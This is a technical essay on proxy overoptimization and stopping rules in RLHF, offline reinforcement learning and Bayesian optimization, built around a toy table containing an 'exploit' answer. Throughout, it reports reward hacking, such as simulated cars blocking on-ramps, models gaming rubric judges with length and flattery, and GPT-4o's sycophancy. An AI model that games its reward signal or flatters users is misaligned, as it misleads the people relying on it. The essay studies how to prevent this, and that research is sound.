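# When to stop optimizing an objective you only partly trust

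## The problem and a small example

Designers of AI systems usually cannot compute what they want, the *true objective*, so they optimize a score they can compute, the *proxy*. The proxy may be a formula someone wrote by hand or a model that learned from data. Optimizing means searching through possible actions, designs or answers for ones that score well. With a good proxy, a modest search usually gives a good result, but a very thorough search can give a terrible one. Several research fields have worked out rules for how thorough the search should be.

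A true objective can be hard to write down. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to measure arrival time, comfort, obedience to traffic law and much else, then weigh them against each other. So designers settle for a simpler proxy. The same researchers study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. The true reward (the negative of total commute time) fell from about −2,300 under ordinary driving to about −57,000.

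Average speed was a reasonable proxy in that story, but there was reason to trust it only on familiar traffic. This is what it means to partly trust a proxy. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) define this precisely using a distribution of cases that the designer trusts and a limit on the proxy's average error over that distribution. The limit gives no information about any single case. A stronger assumption would limit the error in every case, but Laidlaw and colleagues think it rarely fits, because in many realistic examples the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states.

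A strong search tends to end up in those states. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization moves a language model's outputs into regions where the evaluator had little training data and superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) read it as a prediction that optimizing an imperfect proxy will at first improve the true objective and, past some critical point, make it worse.

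### Three settings

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, by collecting reward over many decisions. Offline reinforcement learning replaces trial and error with a fixed dataset of past actions and their outcomes, so the program can't check its estimates by trying new actions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) explains that most medical work is offline because unsafe experiments on patients are unacceptable. The proxy is a policy's value as estimated from the records. The reward itself may be flawed, since one based on length of stay can favor sending people home too early. The estimate is also weakest for treatments that doctors rarely gave, and a learned policy may recommend those treatments. Even a common treatment can look better or worse than it is, because the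 sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture.

Bayesian optimization is for problems where new trials are possible but expensive. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical search for a new material, with 5 to 15 design variables and experiments that each take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. Researchers in such a search explore less than 0.1% of the possible designs. Bayesian optimization fits a *surrogate* to the measurements so far, a proxy that gives every untested design a prediction and a margin of uncertainty. A second formula, the acquisition function, uses both to pick the next experiment, balancing designs with good predictions against designs with uncertain ones. The lab runs the experiment, refits the surrogate and repeats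 the process until it meets its goal or runs out of resources. Because each measurement can correct a wrong surrogate, deciding when to stop means deciding when to stop paying for measurements.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common stage in training chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and fit a *reward model*, a proxy that predicts how much people would like an answer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. If they raise the score too far, they get long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or strings of rare tokens (word fragments) that score well. This is *overoptimization*, where further gains on the proxy lower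 the true objective. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does score higher on the reward model, even on new examples, but that score doesn't fully capture what people want.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it very sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI still says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

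### The running example

Suppose a language model has to answer one question, and its answers come in four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

The current model is the *reference policy*. The designer trusts it as a source of answers and knows how accurate the proxy is on them. Its true average is 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.375, and its average on the proxy is 0.385. The proxy is exactly right on 99 answers in 100 and wrong by 1 point on the other, so its mean squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) also grade reward models by their mean squared error on the reference policy's own answers. In their framework, the true value can represent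 agreement with human preference, or whether an answer passes a proof checker or a set of software tests.

This proxy looks good by the usual checks, since its correlation with the true value is about 0.88 over the reference policy's answers. But full optimization always picks the exploit, which has a perfect proxy score and a true value of 0.

The designer can see the first two columns of numbers, and perhaps knows the error figure of 0.01, but cannot see the last column. The designer cannot detect the problem from the error figure alone, because a proxy that was 0.1 too high on every answer would have the same mean squared error and do no harm, since it would still rank the answers correctly. Spot checks can also miss the problem. A random sample of 100 answers from the reference policy has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no exploit.

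The same table works for the other two settings. If the rows are treatments and the probabilities are how often doctors gave them, it describes an offline problem. If the rows are candidate materials and the proxy column holds the surrogate's predictions, it describes Bayesian optimization, where the lab can pay to measure an entry in the last column. The table is simpler than real problems in one respect, because its reference policy produces every kind of answer at least occasionally, while real optimizers also find outputs that the reference policy would essentially never produce.

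### Measuring regret and distance

*Regret* is the true value of a comparison policy minus the true value of the chosen policy. Compared with a policy that always gives the good answer, the reference policy has a regret of 0.8 − 0.375 = 0.425.

The remaining quantities measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. They are all calculated from the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely an output is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy. If a policy always gives the good answer, the ratio for that answer is 1 / 0.10 = 10. If it always gives the exploit, the ratio for the exploit is 1 / 0.01 = 100.

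*Coverage* is the average density ratio over the policy's own outputs. A policy that gives fair answers half the time and good answers the other half has a coverage of 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.39) + 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.10) ≈ 3.14. The name is a bit confusing, because low coverage is reassuring. It means that the reference policy often produces what this policy produces.

*Chi-squared divergence* is coverage minus one, so it is 3.14 − 1 = 2.14 for the same policy. (Some papers use half of this.) *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* averages the logarithm of the density ratio instead, which gives 0.5 × ln 1.28 + 0.5 × ln 5 ≈ 0.93. Both are zero when the two policies are identical.

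| Policy | True average | Regret against "always good" | Coverage | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.375 | 0.425 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half fair, half good | 0.65 | 0.15 | 3.14 | 2.14 | 0.93 |
| Always good | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 2.30 |
| Always exploit | 0 | 0.8 | 100 | 99 | 4.61 |

Between the last two rows, coverage grows tenfold while the KL divergence doubles, since ln 100 is twice ln 10. A designer who penalizes coverage will therefore treat the exploit quite differently from one who penalizes the KL divergence.

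For policies that make a sequence of decisions, the calculations use the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, discounted so that later steps count for less. When the policy gives one answer to one question, as in the table, the occupancy measure is just the probability of each answer.

### What counts as a stopping rule

A *stopping rule*, taken broadly, is any rule that limits how far a proxy is optimized. The obvious example is halting a training run early. *Best-of-N* draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so N sets the limit. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems as of 2026 subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence from a reference policy. This penalty is also a stopping rule, even though training can continue indefinitely, because at some point moving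 further from the reference policy would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

Other rules restrict the search. Yu and colleagues describe AntBO, an antibody design program that searches only sequences similar to known antibodies that a lab could develop. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes an offline reinforcement learning method that departs from the policy that generated the data only where the dataset has enough examples. Demski and Garrabrant's phrase for the shared aim is "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much".

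Improving the proxy with a larger reward model or new labels changes what the search optimizes, but you still have to decide how far the search should go.

### Three kinds of promise

Stopping rules often come with a mathematical guarantee, and it pays to check what the guarantee compares the result with.

The most modest guarantee is that the new policy will be no worse than the reference policy. In offline reinforcement learning this is called safe policy improvement, and it usually holds with high probability, allowing for a small loss that the designer accepts in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same threshold to define reward hacking: a policy has hacked the proxy if optimizing the proxy took its true value below the reference policy's. In the table, any policy with a true average under 0.375 would count as reward hacking. The guarantee matters to anyone who already has a working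 system, but it is very easy to meet. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can meet it by returning the reference policy unchanged. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a guarantee of this type that holds however bad the learned estimate of value is, which is good for safety but also suggests that the guarantee requires little.

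The choice of reference policy also matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that earlier guarantees applied only when the reference was the policy that collected the data. If a robot's dataset comes from a different task, a guarantee of doing no worse than that policy is useless.

A more ambitious guarantee is that the result will be close to the best achievable, with small regret even against a strong comparison policy. No algorithm can guarantee this against every policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm and a given mean squared error, there is some true objective and some proxy with that error for which the regret is at least ¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error), provided coverage is at least 16. With a mean squared error of 0.01 and coverage of 16, this lower bound is 0.1. So guarantees of this kind are strong only against policies that the reference policy or the dataset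 covers well. They also tend to need more careful tuning. The algorithm of Bhardwaj and colleagues is no worse than its reference policy over a wide range of settings, but their proof that it competes with the best covered policy needs the right setting.

The third guarantee is that the policy is the best in the worst case. The designer lists the possible true objectives, or models of the world, that fit the evidence, and picks the policy whose worst result across the list is highest. This guarantee can be uninformative. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied rules that choose among a few options from a fixed dataset after adjusting each estimate for its uncertainty. They proved that rules that adjust upward, downward or not at all are all optimal in the worst-case sense, so they needed another criterion to justify caution.

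The worst-case guarantee also holds only if the list of possibilities includes the change that actually happens. Zhao warns that otherwise it gives "false comfort". In the running example, suppose the designer knows that the proxy's mean squared error is 0.01 and concludes that the proxy is never off by more than 0.1. In every case on that list, the exploit is worth at least 0.9 and the good answer at least 0.7, so the worst-case rule picks the exploit, even though its true value is 0.

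## Why optimization makes a proxy's errors matter more

A proxy's mean squared error is an average over the reference policy's answers. Optimization makes some of those answers more common and others rarer, so the proxy's average error can be much larger on the new policy's answers. The size of the increase depends on coverage, and most guarantees for stopping rules start from the short calculation that shows this.

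### The basic inequality

Write *w* for an answer's density ratio and *e* for the size of the proxy's error on it. The optimized policy gives each answer *w* times as often as the reference policy does, so the proxy's average error under the optimized policy equals the average of *w* × *e* over the reference policy's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of any product:

average of (*w* × *e*) ≤ √(average of *w*² × average of *e*²)

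All of these averages are over the reference policy's answers. The average of *e*² is the mean squared error. The average of *w*² is coverage, because one factor of *w* turns an average over the reference policy's answers into an average over the optimized policy's answers, and that leaves the average of *w*. So:

average error under the optimized policy ≤ √(coverage × mean squared error)

In the running example the mean squared error is 0.01, which gives these limits.

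| Policy | Coverage | Limit on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Half fair, half good | 3.14 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Always good | 10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Always exploit | 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

The limit is exact for the exploit because Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when *w* and *e* are proportional, meaning that the policy has moved its probability to exactly the answers where the proxy is wrong. The limit is too cautious for the other policies, but the designer can't see the last column and so can't tell which policies those are.

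A policy that maximizes the proxy has a proxy score at least as high as the comparison policy's. It can be truly worse only if the proxy underrates the comparison policy or overrates the chosen one, so its regret is at most the sum of the proxy's average errors on the two policies. Against "always good", that limit is 0.32 + 1.00 = 1.32, while the actual regret is 0.8.

The designer can keep the comparison policy's error small by picking one with a low coverage coefficient. The error of the policy the optimizer chooses is harder to control, because an unrestricted search might select any policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that guarantees for unrestricted optimization typically depend on the highest coverage coefficient of any available policy. Methods that penalize a policy for its uncertainty can get better guarantees, which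 depend only on the comparison policy's coefficient.

### What a low error cannot guarantee

No single threshold for test error makes full optimization safe for every reference policy, because the highest possible coverage is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest answer. In the example, the inequality requires a mean squared error of 0.1² / 100 = 0.0001 to keep the average error under 0.1 for every policy. If the exploit turned up once in a million answers, the requirement would be 0.00000001. A proxy that was wrong only on that exploit would have a mean squared error of 0.000001, which looks excellent, but full optimization would still pick the exploit.

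A cleverer rule can't completely avoid this problem. Suppose the exploit is either worthless, as in the example, or worth 1, in which case the proxy is right about everything. In both cases the mean squared error is at most 0.01 and the designer sees the same scores. If a rule picks the exploit with probability *p*, its regret compared with the best answer is at least 0.8*p* when the exploit is worthless and at least 0.2 × (1 − *p*) when it is worth 1. Both bounds equal 0.16 at *p* = 0.2, and any other *p* makes one of them larger. So every rule, including a random one, has a regret of at least 0.16 in at least one of the two cases.

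*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Huang and colleagues, shows that this holds generally by proving a lower bound on regret of ¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error). The bound applies up to the highest possible coverage, which is 100 for the reference policy in the running example, where the bound reaches ¼ × √(100 × 0.01) = 0.25. The paper also gives an algorithm whose regret is within a constant factor of the bound, so neither can be improved by more than that factor.

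The designer therefore has to assume something about the proxy's errors on rare answers to compete with policies that the reference policy covers poorly. Data from the reference policy will contain very little evidence for or against that assumption.

### Gao's curves

These results limit the damage but don't predict how much will occur. To measure it, people would have to judge the true quality of thousands of answers at every level of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxies on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized a language model against each proxy. Since the gold score was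 easy to compute, they could track it throughout optimization.

The gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted two curves to the change in gold score:

- best-of-N: *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. Roughly, *a* sets the early gains and *b* sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1).

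The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But after they chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, *a* stayed about the same across sizes while *b* shrank steadily. More data also helped, but the researchers found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

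Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so the safe KL limit differs between the two methods.

Collecting new labels partway through should help because it improves the proxy on the model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *b* *d* log *k* to the final gold score. They assumed that *a* and *b* stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. By this formula, going from 8 rounds to 16 adds only as much as going from 1 to 2. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, with diminishing returns.

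One gap in the design is that the gold model is itself a reward model. If human labelers tend to reward answers that only look right, the experiment can't detect the resulting difference between their labels and what people want.

### Measurements on newer models

Later experiments have mostly shown the same pattern. Direct alignment methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) also have the problem, even though they train the language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fits the results of these methods well.

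The decline can also start early. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, includes a best-of-N test on Qwen2.5 models with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, several of the standard reward models leveled off or declined once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 19 answers. The new reward model kept improving throughout the range tested, which is encouraging but shows only that its peak lies further out.

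*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) clarifies the effect of data by repeating Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain in true reward can't exceed a constant times √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. This is because *M* comparisons can identify the best of at most roughly *M* answers, and the best of *M* random draws from a bell curve improves only with √log *M*. A designer should therefore let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the limit does grow this way, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%.

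A straight line in √log *M* fits their measured peaks closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. A line in log *M* fits nearly as well, so the exact formula is still uncertain, but the results rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*.

Many proxies are now language models that read two answers and write a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges to compare stories and then used them to train story-writing models. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that gave only a verdict produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons, as scored by a 32-billion-parameter gold model.

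In one case, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The writer trained with the improved judge reached a gold rating of 803 (on the Elo scale, as in chess), then fell to 501. At the same step, the writer trained with the original judge was at 542. The improved judge gave the higher peak, so it was the better proxy for anyone who stopped training in time.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain. The judges differed in training method as well as format, and the gold model is itself a verdict-only judge, which may have biased the results toward that kind. A follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive.

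All of these experiments use a model as the measure of quality. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, instead used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They found that for gentle optimization, up to a KL divergence *K* of 0.10, the gain in human ratings is close to *A*√*K* + *BK*. *A* depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with the ratings, and *B* describes how the gain starts to depart from *A*√*K*. A few hundred rated items are enough to estimate both before any optimization.

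Choi and colleagues make no forecast for strong optimization, and the running example shows why. Their formulas give *A* ≈ 0.25 and *B* ≈ −0.01 for this example. The predicted gain at a KL divergence of 0.10 is 0.08, which is almost exactly right. Extending the same formula to full optimization, at a KL divergence of 4.61, gives a gain of about 0.5, but the true result is a loss of 0.375.

### Why the tail of the errors matters

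The highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate, so some disappointment is normal under optimization. But overestimation alone doesn't make the true objective fall. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, with both the true value and the noise normally distributed. A fixed share of every gain on the proxy is then real, however hard you optimize. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true values, the share is 1 / 1.25 = 80%. Since their gold scores did fall, the proxy's errors must have been something other than independent, normally distributed noise.

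El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose one answer is worthless and another is worth 1. To score 10, the worthless answer needs an error of 10 and the other needs an error of 9. If an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, nearly all the answers that score 10 will be good ones. If the two errors are about equally common, the score is almost useless for telling good answers from worthless ones.

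The table gives the worthless answer's chance of reaching a given score, divided by the good answer's chance. It uses a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with rate 1, and a power law in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls as *x* to the power −2.5. The last column gives El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results for each type of error.

| Errors | Score of at least 10 | Score of at least 100 | True value as selection tightens |
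|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00007 | Almost 0 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | 0.37 | 0.37 | Levels off |
| Power law | 0.77 | 0.98 | Rises, then falls back to its starting level |

The last two results assume that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the errors have the lighter tail, the proxy stays excellent under any amount of selection, because the highest scores come mostly from very good answers. Heavy-tailed errors can also cause a KL penalty to fail.

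For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection based on the correlation between the proxy and the true objective. By this limit, a designer should keep at least the top 49% of candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

So far the errors have been independent of the true value, and the worst outcome in the table is that optimization achieves nothing. Optimization can do severe harm when the errors are largest on bad answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail where the true value is lower. As selection tightens, the average true value of the selected answers falls without limit. The running example is a mild version of this, since its only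 error is a large overestimate of a worthless answer.

Real proxies often have errors of this kind. When a language model grades answers against a written rubric, the score reflects both quality and biases toward length, flattery and claims of correctness, which a wrong answer can include as easily as a right one, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose proxy underestimated how addictive its content was. Across 100,000 settings, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. The setting with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539.

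Average true value can also change direction more than once as optimization increases. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that, as N grows in best-of-N, average true value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This is right when true value rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, as in the running example, but they state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that, ranked by the proxy, the bottom 50% of answers are worth 0, the next 40% are worth 1, the next 9.9% are worth 0 and the top 0.1% are worth 1. The average true value is 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and almost 1 for best-of-10,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, though they warn that the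 calculations may not be reliable.

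## Early stopping: halting a run or capping the number of samples

Developers can limit optimization most directly by halting a training run before it finishes or, when they use best-of-N, by drawing fewer samples. Knowing when to stop is hard because the proxy score keeps rising after the true objective has started to fall. A stopping rule therefore needs information besides the proxy score, such as a limit on how wrong the proxy can be or trusted labels for some of the answers.

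### Why a training run turns against the true objective

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation for problems with a finite number of states and actions. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list with one number for each combination of state and action. The policy's *return*, its total discounted reward, is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so return is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize.

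Since return is linear, each reward function has a single direction in which its return rises fastest. Inside the polytope, an optimizer can move in exactly the proxy's direction, and the true return rises too if the true objective's direction is less than 90 degrees away. Eventually the run reaches a face of the polytope, where the policy has stopped taking some action in some state and can't take it any less often. The run then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true objective's direction, the true return falls while the proxy return is still rising.

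A run can reach many faces and turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that with steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. As the run continues, it turns further from the proxy's own direction, so the true return becomes more likely to fall.

### Stopping at a known angle

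Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ. (Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after removing any part of a reward function that doesn't affect how policies compare, so an angle of zero means that the two objectives rank all policies identically.) If the run is moving at an angle α to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true objective's direction could be as large as α + θ. If that sum is more than 90 degrees, the true return might be falling.

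The designer can work out α from the proxy alone, because the proxy gain per unit of distance is cos α times the length of the proxy's reward vector. For limits of up to 90 degrees, α + θ exceeds 90 degrees exactly when cos α is less than sin θ. So the designer should stop before the first step where

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

With a limit of 30 degrees, sin θ is one half, so the run should stop when the proxy would rise at less than half its fastest possible rate. The threshold is 17% with a limit of 10 degrees and 87% with a limit of 60 degrees. The preprint's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, so anyone implementing the rule should use this formula, which is the paper's Corollary 1.

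If θ is right, the true return never falls during the run, so the result is at least as good as the starting policy. Under steepest ascent, the stopping point is also the last one with this guarantee, because the next step would lower the return for at least one possible true objective, even though it would raise it for most of the others. With other optimizers, the rule may stop the run too early, but the true return still never falls. The same paper derives an objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case return in the whole polytope instead of along a single run.

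### What the rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments: grids with up to 14 squares on a side, grids with a cliff along one edge, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each one, they picked a true reward function at random and made ten proxies by blending it with another random one in different proportions. Without early stopping, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the resulting 30,400 data points.

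The rule prevented every fall, excluding 320 data points where the researchers' program failed for numerical reasons. But it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the random environments, half of the runs lost almost nothing, while in the cliff grids the median loss was over 40%. A few runs ended with more true reward because they stopped early.

It makes sense that the rule gives up a lot of reward, since in about four runs in five the true reward wouldn't have fallen anyway. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true objective. I wouldn't read the rule's perfect safety record as evidence about real proxies, because the researchers knew both reward functions and could calculate the angle between them, which a designer can't do.

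### When the angle is wrong

If θ is too large, the run stops earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if θ is too small, the rule can, in the worst case, do as much harm as unrestricted optimization.

A designer can easily choose a θ that is too small, because the angle gives every state and action equal weight, even those the reference policy rarely produces. In the running example, the proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with the true value over the reference policy's answers. This corresponds to an angle of 28 degrees, so a designer might set θ to 30 degrees. But with equal weight on all four kinds of answer, the angle is about 91 degrees. At that angle no step is safe, so a designer who knew it would keep the reference policy.

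With θ set to 30 degrees, steepest ascent first removes all the poor answers, and the true average falls from 0.375 to 0.366. The proxy can still rise at 59% of its fastest rate, which is above the 50% threshold, so the run continues until it has removed the fair answers too. The rate then drops to 23% and the run stops. By then, 66% of the answers are exploits and the true average is 0.269, down from 0.375 at the start.

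The rule also requires the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in large environments such as language modelling, where every possible partial text is a separate state.

### Watching a trusted score

A simpler method is to evaluate the model at intervals during training, using a test the developers trust more than the proxy, and stop when the score falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cloud platforms that train models for many customers. Its program halts a run after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeps the best version of the model so far.

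They tested the program only in simulation. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest it rose, with some noise, until the end. The program caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Halting runs at a fixed point wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run.

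The results depended heavily on how often the platform evaluated each model. By default, it evaluated after every 15% of the run, so there were only two or three evaluations after the peak. A rule that waited for four consecutive falls therefore almost never stopped a run. Evaluating after every 5% saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with about 10% at the default interval and less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%.

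These numbers mainly show that the method handles noisy scores, since the simulated runs had the single rise and fall that it is designed to detect. It isn't guaranteed to work on real runs, and it would halt one that dipped twice before recovering. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence from real training. It used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, early stopping gave a higher win rate than training against the same reward model with a KL penalty.

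### Choosing the number of samples

Best-of-N makes the tradeoff easy to see because N is its only setting. In the running example, it returns an exploit whenever at least one of the N answers is an exploit, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

| N | Chance of returning the exploit | Average proxy score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.385 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.633 | 0.584 |
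| 14 | 13% | 0.768 | 0.636 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.843 | 0.583 |
| 76 | 53% | 0.907 | 0.373 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.990 | 0.039 |

The true average peaks at N = 14 and is below the reference policy's 0.375 from N = 76 onward. Extra samples mostly replace poor and fair answers with good ones up to the peak, and mostly replace good answers with exploits after it.

The designer can't see the last column, but Huang and colleagues show how to choose N from the proxy's mean squared error and the coverage of a comparison policy. Write *C* for the coverage and ε for the square root of the mean squared error. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is large enough compared with *C*, the regret of best-of-N is at most roughly

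*C* / N + ε√N

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The *C* / N part covers the risk that none of the N answers is as good as one from the comparison policy, and it shrinks as N grows. The ε√N part covers the proxy's errors. It comes from the basic inequality in the previous section: best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before, so its own coverage is at most N, and the proxy's average error is at most √(N × mean squared error).

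The two parts are equal when N = (*C* / ε)^(2/3). In the running example, "always good" has a coverage of 10 and ε is 0.1, so N ≈ 22, or about 38 with the logarithmic factor. Both are above the best value of 14 but do reasonably well, with true averages of 0.62 and 0.54. The bound itself is useless here, because at N = 22 it is 0.92 even without the constants, which is more than the highest possible regret of 0.8. The actual regret is 0.18.

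### The limits of tuning N

With N chosen this way, the regret bound for best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3). The best possible algorithm has a bound proportional to ε, which is much smaller when the proxy is accurate. If ε fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, the best algorithm's bound would shrink by a factor of 1,000, while the bound for best-of-N would shrink by a factor of only 100.

A better analysis wouldn't close this gap, because Huang and colleagues prove that for every N there is a problem where the comparison policy has low coverage and best-of-N still has regret of at least around ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They also construct problems where the regret grows with ε√N, so drawing too many samples can be that harmful. Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which must be large enough to find good answers and small enough to avoid the proxy's errors. InferenceTimePessimism, the optimal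 algorithm from the same paper, uses a separate setting for each purpose.

Best-of-N does better if the comparison policy's *highest* density ratio, *M*, is low, and not just the average ratio that defines coverage. You could imitate the comparison policy by drawing answers from the reference policy and accepting each one with a suitable probability, which averages 1 / *M*. The chance of rejecting all N answers is then at most e^(−N/*M*), which shrinks far faster than *C* / N. With N at about *M* × ln(1/ε), the regret is at most around ε√*M*, up to a logarithmic factor, so this bound is proportional to ε. For "always good", the highest and average ratios are both 10, and the formula gives N ≈ 23.

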